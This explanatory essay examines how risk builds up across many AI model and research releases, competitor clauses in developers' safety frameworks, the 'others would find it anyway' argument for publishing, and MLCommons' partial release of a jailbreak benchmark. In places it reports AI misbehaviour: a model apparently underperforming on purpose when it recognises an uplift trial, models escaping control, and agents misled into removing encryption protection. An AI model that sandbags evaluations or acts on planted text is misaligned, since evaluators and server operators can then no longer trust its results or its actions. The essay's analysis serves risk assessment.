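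Trials with beginners may also miss the people whom a release helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that the misuse risk from the largest downloadable models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes so much computing power and expertise. Such groups are hard to recruit for a trial.

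*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model could also distort the results of an uplift trial by recognising the trial and performing below its ability. The trial could then understate how much the model would help users outside it. The paper gives this behaviour as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results.

Finally, trials are slow compared with AI development. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and they caution against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until those results appear, the best laboratory evidence on beginners is about models from mid-2025.

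## Can many small releases add up to a large risk?

OpenAI may have been right that gpt-oss added little to the models people could already use, but that finding covers only one release. Other developers may each truthfully report the same about their own releases. *Incremental exposure* is the accumulation of risk over many such releases.

Suppose criminals in one country carry out 1,000 successful telephone frauds a year, and AI developers agree never to release a model that would raise the number by more than 15%. Each new model raises it by 10%, and each developer measures the increase from the number of frauds just before its own release.

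| Releases so far | Frauds a year | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 1,100 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,210 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1,611 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2,594 | 10% | 159% |

The agreement never stops a release, yet ten releases multiply the number of frauds by 2.6:

1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

If the developers had counted from the original 1,000, the agreement would have stopped the second release, which brings the total increase to 21%.

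Percentages also hide how much each release adds. The first adds 100 frauds a year and the tenth adds 236, although both are 10% increases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. An absolute limit of 150 extra frauds per release would stop the sixth release in the example but would still allow any number of releases that each add fewer.

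A developer can stay within either kind of limit by taking smaller steps. A model that raises the number of frauds by 40% would break the 15% rule, but three successive versions that each raise it by 12% would comply, even though together they raise it by about 40%.

The 10% figure is an assumption, and real releases may combine differently. If all ten models help swindlers in the same way, nine of them may add nothing, leaving the total at 1,100. If each model helps with frauds in a different language, the increases might add up, giving 2,000. The total reaches 2,594 only if each release makes the existing tools more useful, for example when one model writes the script and another imitates a relative's voice.

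Developers would struggle to tell these cases apart, because experiments seldom detect a 10% relative increase. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial with beginners, a trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7.3%. Ten ordinary-sized trials, each comparing a new model with the last one, could all find no significant difference while the success rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

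### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

A 2025 paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describes two baselines that developers can use to measure marginal risk. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews the safety policies of major language model developers and finds that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. According to the paper, if developers use a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

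The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use and be more open about the factors behind the risk. It also recommends that they prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. This last recommendation is the hardest to follow because no single developer controls the total risk.

Each baseline is useful for a different decision. In the fraud example, stopping the tenth release would prevent 236 of the 1,594 additional frauds. A developer deciding whether to go ahead has good reason to want that number, and only a post-AI baseline gives it. But it doesn't show whether 2,594 frauds a year is tolerable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most mature safety-critical industries use set criteria and a stable baseline to judge the risk that remains after precautions.

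"Post-AI" is ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a company could include its own systems in the baseline or only its competitors' systems. If the company includes its own systems, its past releases make its next one look safer.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce every year. Even if researchers block AI tools for a control group, the volunteers can still find web pages written with AI and use what they have already learned from chatbots. A 2023 baseline in a later experiment is therefore partly an estimate.

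### What the developers' policies allow

Many leading developers have published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that set out when a model needs stronger precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted 13 organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

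The table compares four of the policies. Anthropic's wording is from July 2026, and the other three are as Williams and colleagues quoted them in October 2025.

| Policy | What the company compares its model with | What a competitor's release can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | For novel chemical and biological weapons, a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023" | Anthropic may use it to help justify going ahead, under extra conditions |
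| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Another developer's model that has a dangerous capability but lacks "comparable safeguards" | OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | "other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Google DeepMind may adjust its security level |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | A danger that another model already creates may not count as critical |

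OpenAI's clause has the most explicit conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not contain the clause.

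In 2025, Google DeepMind removed one clause about competitors and changed another. In February it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and in September it dropped that sentence. In June, the Frontier Model Forum quoted Google as allowing weaker security for a model if similar models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks." By September, Google required only that those similar models had weaker security. The new condition is easier to check, but it no longer depends on whether those models have caused any harm.

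A model meets Meta's critical threshold if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model." If two companies each release a model that makes the same scenario possible, then under a literal reading neither model meets the threshold, because the other model could still make the scenario possible. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

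Anthropic has changed its position several times. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. By May 2025, the policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

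Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit the company to meeting the industry-wide standards alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

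Anthropic now has to do more when it justifies a release by pointing to competitors. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on its own small share of that risk to justify a release, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of its justification, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, must both approve the report. Anthropic also says it will report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, whatever its competitors do.

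Competitors' precautions can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay its own work until it has done so. A highly capable model here is one that can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically, so the promise does not cover an ordinary release.

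Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. One commenter on the discussion page *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive," which slightly overstates the contrast, since the 2025 version already had an exception for competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than promises a company won't keep, but that the result depends on how other companies react.

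### When would total risk stay the same?

Companies justify competitor clauses by arguing that if a dangerous model is already available, weaker safeguards on a similar model change little. Williams and colleagues consider this argument intuitively reasonable but find that it depends on conditions that often don't hold.

People can misuse a competitor's model only if they know it exists. Suppose 1,000 people want help writing scam letters, but only 100 have heard of an obscure chatbot that will provide it. If a company removes the safeguards from a famous chatbot with the same abilities, the other 900 can get help too, so the number of people with access grows tenfold without any new capability.

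Switching models must also be easy. Williams and colleagues think it probably is in most cases, though moving from a company's service to a downloadable model can be harder. For example, a person who already uses a famous chatbot may lack the equipment or patience to run a downloadable one.

Finally, the two models must be no more useful together than apart. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths and a person can use each for the part of a task it does better. This is how the increases in the fraud example could multiply.

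These conditions apply only to deliberate misuse. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice by accident, harm grows with the number of people who use such chatbots, even if every user could have found an equally bad chatbot elsewhere. Risk also adds up when models act against their developers' wishes. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second, independent model with the same chance almost doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

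A company also needs reliable information about its competitor. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the threshold for them. A competitor's model is harder to judge, because the competitor may exaggerate the model's performance and keep some safeguards confidential. Williams and colleagues add that commercial pressure could encourage the company making the judgement to err in its own favour.

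They describe two ways in which standards could fall even if every company judged the risk correctly. In a race to the bottom, one careless company lowers its safeguards and others quickly follow. In a "boiling frog" case, many companies make small reductions over a long period and nobody notices the total. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer limits the first danger, but the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI's safeguards may fall.

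Other industries also use moving baselines, but usually with stricter rules. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that new systems must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Under such a rule, the baseline can improve but not get worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

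### Objections to marginal risk, and the industry's reply

Some critics think developers should never use marginal risk to justify dangerous work. They argue that a driver can't excuse speeding past a school by saying that other drivers do the same, and that a company whose product might kill millions of people shouldn't be able to use that excuse either. They also think the concept discourages cooperation, because each company takes its competitors' recklessness as given instead of trying to agree on limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the similar concern that if companies count the risk from models they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

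Critics also point out that very few companies build the most advanced models. If ten companies contribute equally to an unacceptable risk, each company's tenth may still be unacceptable on its own.

When several companies could cause the same disaster, the risk each one adds depends on the risk from the others. If each of ten companies independently has a 1% chance of causing it, the total chance is 9.6%, and the tenth company adds 0.9 percentage points. If each has a 50% chance, the total is 99.9%, but the tenth company adds only 0.1 points. The tenth company's marginal risk is therefore lower in the more dangerous industry, which is a serious flaw in a measure that companies use to decide whether to go ahead.

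Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

Defenders of the more careful companies reply that their case rests on benefits, not marginal risk. They believe these companies improve the odds of a good outcome by doing safety research and influencing others. This could be true even if the companies add substantial risk, so it does not show that any particular release is safe.

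The Frontier Model Forum, to which all six companies belong, defends moving baselines. It says a baseline fixed in 2023, for example, could handicap development if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies could not sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. A fixed baseline would also ignore changes in threats that are unrelated to AI, the Forum says. But it acknowledges that moving baselines carry their own danger, which it calls "risk creep," and considers the choice of baseline an open question.

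The handicap is real for a company that holds back, but it doesn't change how much risk there is. A company can measure against a fixed baseline and still decide to release its model because stopping alone would achieve little. It would then have to tell the public that total risk had risen. Anthropic's present policy comes close to this by requiring an account of absolute risk even when the company relies on the argument that its own share is small. The Forum's argument works better against an automatic limit, such as a ban on any model that raises risk 15% above the 2023 level. Under such a ban, the first few companies could use up the whole allowance, and a later model would have to wait even if it were safer and more useful.

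### Papers, datasets and benchmarks

Most of the literature on incremental exposure is about models. Risks from other kinds of research can also accumulate, though they do not always multiply. Ten surveys of the same fraud techniques overlap so much that a scammer needs only one. Ten datasets of scam letters may add up, because someone can combine them to train a model. Old chatbot rankings do not add up, because they go out of date when companies replace the models, but a benchmark remains useful to people who would misuse it as long as it is regularly updated.

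Compounding is most likely when papers supply different pieces of the same project. In the earlier model, a person had a 0.5 probability of finding each of five pieces. If five teams each publish a different piece in turn, each release doubles the person's chance of having the full set, but the first adds about 3 percentage points and the last adds 50. The last team could truthfully say that its piece was no more revealing than the others and that the other four were already public.

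Moving baselines are also a problem for papers. Researchers who call something "already public" usually mean public on the day they submit their manuscript, so their baseline includes last year's papers on the same misuse. A team that cites its own previous paper to show that information is already public is like a company that includes its earlier models in the baseline. Researchers could partly correct for this by asking what readers could do before the line of work began, as well as just before the new paper.

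The condition about awareness applies to papers almost unchanged. A technique presented at a leading conference reaches far more people than the same technique in an obscure thesis, so researchers can tell little about what the conference paper adds from knowing that the thesis exists.

Competitor clauses are harder to apply to research publication. A company that weakens its safeguards can restore them later if it runs the model on its own servers, but researchers cannot recall a paper. The closest equivalent is a team that releases its prompts or code because a rival team has done so. This could lead research teams to keep lowering their standards in response to one another, and each release would be harder to reverse than a company's change to its safeguards.

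The arguments about accidents and loss of control mostly don't apply to papers, because a paper can't escape anyone's control or give bad advice to someone who asked for help with something else. The critics' point about the small number of companies doesn't apply either, because thousands of teams publish AI research. One paper's share of the total risk can therefore be negligible even if the total is not. In that case, asking each team to assess its own share would miss the problem, and only someone who followed the whole subject would notice it.

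### Does each release also strengthen defences?

Risk need not accumulate if banks, companies and governments learn from each release. In the fraud example, defences would have to cut the number of frauds by 9.1% after every release to keep it at 1,000. If they cut it by only 5% each time, the number would still rise by 55% after ten releases.

Defences also take time. Suppose developers release a model every three months, and a new defence completely cancels each model's effect one year after the model's release. About four models then have no matching defence at any given time, so the number of frauds levels off at about 1,460. The defences stop fraud from increasing further, but it remains 46% higher for as long as the releases continue.

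In Project Glasswing, disclosures of software flaws rose without a clear rise in attacks, which is some evidence that defenders can keep up. But the companies involved had a model that attackers lacked, so the result supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports releasing the same thing to everyone at once.

Companies also improve their own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal it had set for January 2027. The goal was to have an internal method that found ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic judged its own success, and finding a weakness does not fix it. The improvement came from work inside the company, so it is not evidence that publishing a model or paper strengthens defences.

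The claim that publishing helps defenders is most plausible for the first paper to report a problem. An early study of AI scam letters may lead banks to change their procedures. A tenth study may still help if it tests a countermeasure or shows that the problem has grown, but banks learn little if it only repeats the warning. If it also makes the technique easier to use, it can add risk even though the warning is no longer useful.

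Anthropic has concluded that its safeguards will not automatically keep pace with its models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause reflects the company's judgement rather than a measurement of risk. It is compatible with the July 2026 policy, which warned about the dangers of pausing development alone but left Anthropic free to hold back its models whenever it thought that necessary.

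## When is "others would find it anyway" a good reason to publish?

Some researchers defend publishing a paper or code by saying that others would find the result anyway, so withholding it would protect nobody. Similarly, a company that pauses its releases gains little safety if a rival releases an equivalent model the next week.

An invented example shows what this argument leaves open. A student discovers a trick for jumping the online queue for concert tickets and wants to post it, arguing that ticket touts would find it anyway. Three groups want to use the trick. For simplicity, anyone who finds it unaided can also use it.

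| Group | People | Would find the trick within a year | Could use it if the student posts it | Extra users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional touts | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Hobby programmers | 200 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| Other fans | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The student is right about the touts, but the post still raises the number of people who can jump the queue from 29 to 140. It also gives the 29 the trick sooner. If they would have found it at times spread evenly through the year, they get it six months early on average. And if the student posts a program that automates the trick, most of the 1,000 other fans could use it, although none of them would have worked out the trick.

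The ticket company also needs time to close the gap. If it can do that in two weeks, the student can warn the company first and post the trick afterwards. If the student says nothing, the gap will still be open when touts find the trick. That is a strong reason to warn the company, but not to tell everyone else before it has acted.

### Who would find it?

According to Lewis and colleagues, researchers can widely share a discovery that is easy to make if the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, but sharing is riskier if they are many and unsophisticated. In the ticket example, posting the trick would be nearly harmless if only the ten touts wanted it.

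Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, add that a person must be able to apply what they read. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The hobby programmers are in that zone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, such as governments, because withholding research is least likely to affect them.

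Who benefits from a publication depends on what researchers release. Code mainly helps less capable people, but a new scientific insight can help even very capable people who had not quite reached it. Model weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model.

Sometimes people worry that others will make a dangerous discovery by accident. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mouse virus killed mice vaccinated against the original, which raised fears about smallpox. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a more dangerous virus without realising the risk. Another team at the researchers' institution thought the result was predictable and concluded that nobody should have done the experiment.

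The government's reasoning is better than the usual appeal to rediscovery because it explains how publication could prevent harm. But it supports publishing a warning more than publishing a method. A laboratory that might encounter the danger by accident needs to know that it exists, but may not need to know how to reproduce it.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. They also gain little if they don't read research, can't understand it, or would still need a lot of money and expertise to act on it. Knowledge meant for defence can help them too, since attackers may learn to avoid a detection system by studying it.

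Defenders may also have the knowledge already, which makes a warning redundant. If they don't, the benefit depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt one. The larger the possible harm, the more it matters which side gains most. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth.

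Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and disregard the common claims that another group will soon publish the same thing or that their own paper adds little to the existing literature. Otherwise, ten teams might each publish because they expect the other nine to, even if all ten would prefer that nobody did.

This is a good answer to predictions about rival teams, but it is less convincing about papers that already exist, because attackers can read those whatever the field decides now. If researchers ignored existing papers, a harmless restatement would look as risky as the original discovery. It seems more sensible to count what people can already find and use, but not what other teams might publish later. This approach still leaves the problem of moving baselines. As a partial remedy, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest assessing a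 whole strand of research as well as the single paper.

### Why computer security is a poor guide

Many AI researchers have borrowed their views on disclosure from computer security, where people who find flaws usually publish them after warning the vendor. Shevlane and Dafoe think this norm makes sense for software because vendors can usually patch a flaw quickly. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

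The norm works less well where a fix is expensive or impossible. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in locks that open with a master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone build better shelters.

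Shevlane and Dafoe expect many forms of AI misuse to resemble these cases, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and sometimes flagging real people as fakes.

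A 2020 theoretical paper tentatively concludes that publication will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI cases. Its argument applies unevenly to current research. The computer security norm of disclosure fits research on finding software flaws fairly well, but not research on scam letters.

### How often do people find the same flaw?

Researchers have also estimated how often separate groups find the same security flaw in software. These estimates matter when a government finds a flaw in popular software and must choose whether to report it for repair or keep it secret for spying. Keeping it secret is more dangerous if criminals or foreign governments are likely to find it too.

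In 2017 RAND published an analysis of one group's collection of exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would independently discover a given flaw was less than 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% within a year. Over the whole period, 40% of the flaws became public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery in records of more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported to software developers. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 found a rate of just under 8%.

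The difference is larger than it appears from the headline figures. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. So for Chrome, a second party reported more than 6% of the flaws within a month, while RAND's rate was below 1% after three months.

The studies' findings probably differ partly because they looked at different flaws. Many people search popular browsers for flaws, and companies pay for reports, so searchers are likely to find the same ones. A group that wants its exploits to keep working has a reason to choose flaws that others will miss. Herr and colleagues also point out that skilled organisations can combine flaws that less capable groups would find too difficult to use.

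What counts as a rediscovery also affects the result. Herr and colleagues lowered their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox after a manual check. Some apparent duplicates in the Chrome records came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

Both studies can miss people who find a flaw and tell nobody. Jason Healey of Columbia University raised this objection to the RAND study (The Intercept, 2017). RAND counted rediscoveries that became public, but critics of secret stockpiles worry about spies and criminals, who have strong reasons to keep their discoveries secret. Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of evidence about such discoveries, from a leaked set of US National Security Agency hacking tools. The tools used five serious flaws, one of which another party had already found. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on this 20%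 rate because nobody outside the agency knows how typical those five flaws were.

Even with these gaps, the figures do not support a blanket claim that others would find it anyway. Android flaws had the highest rate of rediscovery, but the records show only one finder for almost four in five of them. The claim is more plausible over ten years than over three months, so people who make it need to say which period they mean.

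AI has probably made the older rates too low. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without catching it. Before such models existed, a researcher could reasonably have expected both flaws to stay hidden. Now anyone with a comparable model might find them, and people who run the same model on the same code may well find the same flaws.

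The change can also be sudden. In one test on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A judgement about what attackers could do by themselves may therefore be out of date as soon as they can use a newer model.

None of these figures is a rate for AI research. Two people can find exactly the same software flaw because it is a specific mistake in one program. But two teams that study scam letters may reach similar conclusions by different methods, and one team's version may be much easier to misuse.

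### GPT-2 and the replication argument

The rediscovery argument was central to the dispute over GPT-2. When OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019, critics replied that others could easily build one like it. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought a gradual release would not be very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, although she said it might set a precedent.

OpenAI began releasing larger and larger versions in May. Before it released the largest, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same and that withholding part of the work was therefore futile.

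The students showed that people with their training could replicate the model, but not that scammers could or that any were trying. Publishing the model also let people who could not have built it download it. The students could have reported how long the work took and what it cost without releasing the model. That would have been nearly as good evidence that replication was easy, though harder for outsiders to check.

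One of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, while people who find software flaws often wait only about one. But a vendor can use that month to prepare a patch, while nobody could make the public less trusting of written text so quickly. A longer delay might have been necessary, or any delay might have been useless, and the comparison with software doesn't show which.

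Other teams used the computer security analogy to defend more openness. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to help people study and detect it. They published the code but at first gave the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email. Richard Socher of Salesforce initially said models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers could guard against them only if they had access to such models.

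OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019. By then, according to The Decoder, the feared harms had not occurred and alternatives were already available. The absence of these harms does not show whether the delay worked, because we would see the same result if GPT-2 had never been dangerous. The alternatives also caused no visible harm, which suggests that the danger was small, although some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

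Staged release did not become common. Companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, until Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. Even if rivals soon catch up, as critics could again argue they will, a short delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it. The companies in Project Glasswing could use it to find and patch flaws.

### How three recent papers use the argument

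Three papers from 2026 justify publication partly on the grounds that people could misuse the same methods without the papers. They differ in how much evidence they give and in what they release.

In January, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that AI tools could identify some of the people in a public set of interviews. Anthropic had released 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Scientists discussed published work in 24 of them, and Li traced six of those interviews to specific publications, some of which had only one author.

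In *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) studied AI agents that edit server settings. Han reports that misleading text could cause an agent to remove a form of encryption that protects data from future quantum computers. This happened in all 40 trials of the main test and in none of the 40 trials with neutral text. The third paper is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, the October study of AI search.

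| Paper | What the researchers considered already available | Evidence for this | What they released | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | AI agents that can search the web | Widely available tools identified people at low cost | Results and an outline of the method | Identities, code, detailed prompts and steps |
| *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* | Commercial manipulation services | Advertisements from 13 providers and one test purchase | Measurements and the list of search questions | Content templates and other tools |
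| Han | The ability to write similar misleading text | Han's judgement that it is not difficult to rediscover | Test texts, prompts, code and raw records | Answer keys, the names of people who labelled data, and private encryption keys |

Li's evidence mainly shows that the method is easy to use. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents, and a version that required no programming worked about as well. This supports the claim that a motivated person could do it, but it doesn't show that many people would think of trying. Li says only that attackers could plausibly discover the method and may already be doing so. Earlier researchers had re-identified people in other datasets, which makes it more likely that someone would have had the idea.

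Ease of use is also a reason for caution. Most readers can't use a method that is hard to apply, but a paper may give them most of what they lacked if anyone can apply its method after hearing the idea. Li reduces this risk by omitting the prompts and detailed steps but can't remove it, because readers still learn that the method works.

The day after Anthropic released the interviews, Li suggested that it hide them, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that removing details was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." By 8 January it had clarified the dataset's description but taken no further action, although hiding the interviews would have been simple. The paper can still warn people who are considering similar interviews, but it does little for participants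 whose transcripts others have already downloaded.

The AI search study has better evidence that misuse does not depend on its publication. Between January 2025 and March 2026, its researchers found 13 companies that advertised ways to make clients more visible in AI-generated answers. The researchers paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor delivered 13 public posts within half an hour, and an AI search service cited one of them within the next hour.

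The researchers acknowledge that one purchase shows that a service can work, but not how often such services succeed, and they treat the companies' advertisements as claims rather than evidence of effectiveness. They also concede that manipulators could use their measurements to choose targets. The vendors may already have some of this information, but the study does not show that they have all of it.

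Defenders are well placed to respond here because each AI search company can change how its own system selects sources. The researchers reported their findings to all ten companies, and six acknowledged them. But the researchers have not tested the defences they recommend, so it is uncertain how much the warning will help.

Han makes the broadest claim and releases the most. Han argues in the ethics statement that the misleading text is not difficult to rediscover, and that withholding it would prevent independent verification while hardly making an attack more difficult. It is plausible that others could rediscover the text, because it reads like ordinary technical advice, and agents removed the protection in 5 of 180 trials even without an attacker. But the ethics statement includes no test of this. Han could have asked a few engineers who had not seen the text to write their own, then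 checked privately how often their versions worked.

Han reasonably argues that publishing helps defenders. Server operators may never notice that the protection is gone, because nothing visibly breaks, but they can use the released software to check their systems. Developers can also make agents less likely to remove the protection. One of the models Han tested never removed it in 30 trials, and adding a policy instruction stopped another from removing it in all 40 of its trials.

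The argument that others need the text to verify the findings is weaker, because it conflicts with the claim that rediscovery is easy. If attackers can easily write text that works, other researchers can too, and they can use it to check the central finding. They would need Han's text only to reproduce the exact results, and Han could share it on request, as Han has already promised to do with the answer keys.

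## What do research teams publish, and what do they hold back?

In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, published a benchmark of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get an AI system to produce content it would normally refuse. MLCommons collected all of the attacks from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so it could have released everything on the grounds that the techniques were already known.

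The MLCommons consortium chose a *partial release*, which means publishing the finding while withholding some data, code, prompts or detailed results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains what the consortium published and what it withheld.

| Part of the benchmark | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each of the eight AI systems | An overall grade, and how much less safe the system becomes under attack | Results for each type of harm and each category of attack |
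| Results for all eight systems together | Results for each type of harm and each category of attack | – |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The particular attacks, the prompts and the code |
| Automated grading | The stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models, prompts and thresholds that produce the grades |

Pooling the results hides which system is weakest on each type of harm. Suppose the eight systems together give unsafe answers to 20% of the prompts about one type of harm. Each system might fail on 20% of them, or one might fail on 90% and the other seven on 10% each. Readers learn that the problem exists, but someone who wants help causing that harm can't tell which system to try. The drawback is that a school can't tell which system to avoid.

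The information MLCommons withheld would mostly save people the work of choosing the attacks, getting them to run and comparing the results. Withholding it gives modest protection, because anyone can download all eight systems and test them.

### How MLCommons judged each type of harm

MLCommons treated every disclosure decision as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result. It also judged material by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than its typical harm. A result that MLCommons withholds now can still appear in the next version, but in the meantime people are choosing AI systems without that information.

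For each type of harm, MLCommons considered how severe and widespread the damage could be and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considered whether the content has a lawful use, how sophisticated the people likely to act on it are, and whether attackers mainly lack information or mainly lack materials. The last question matters most for a benchmark of known techniques, because extra information adds little risk if attackers mainly lack materials.

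Indiscriminate weapons did badly on these criteria because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and because a lack of specialised knowledge is one of the things that holds attackers back. MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results for this category.

Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised MLCommons that scores showing which systems produce such content would be valuable to organisations that respond to this abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

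MLCommons adopted a member organisation's suggestion that it publish results this sensitive only with margins of error. The first version can't meet that condition for any type of harm, partly because it uses only 24 original prompts for each. If one system gives unsafe answers to 6 of 24 prompts (25%) and another to 10 (42%), the 95% confidence intervals run from about 12% to 45% and from about 24% to 61%, so the difference could easily be chance. MLCommons turns each original prompt into several jailbreaks, which produces more answers to grade but is not as good as having more original prompts.

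The automated grader also makes more mistakes than MLCommons wants, and it returns only a yes or a no. Any margin of error calculated now would leave out the uncertainty in the grading. So this version omits detailed results on defamation or copyright because they are not accurate enough, not necessarily because publishing them would be dangerous.

### Keeping the test unseen

MLCommons had another reason to keep its prompts secret. If it published them, developers could train their systems on them and get better scores without making the systems any safer. This problem is unrelated to misuse and would also affect a benchmark of school arithmetic.

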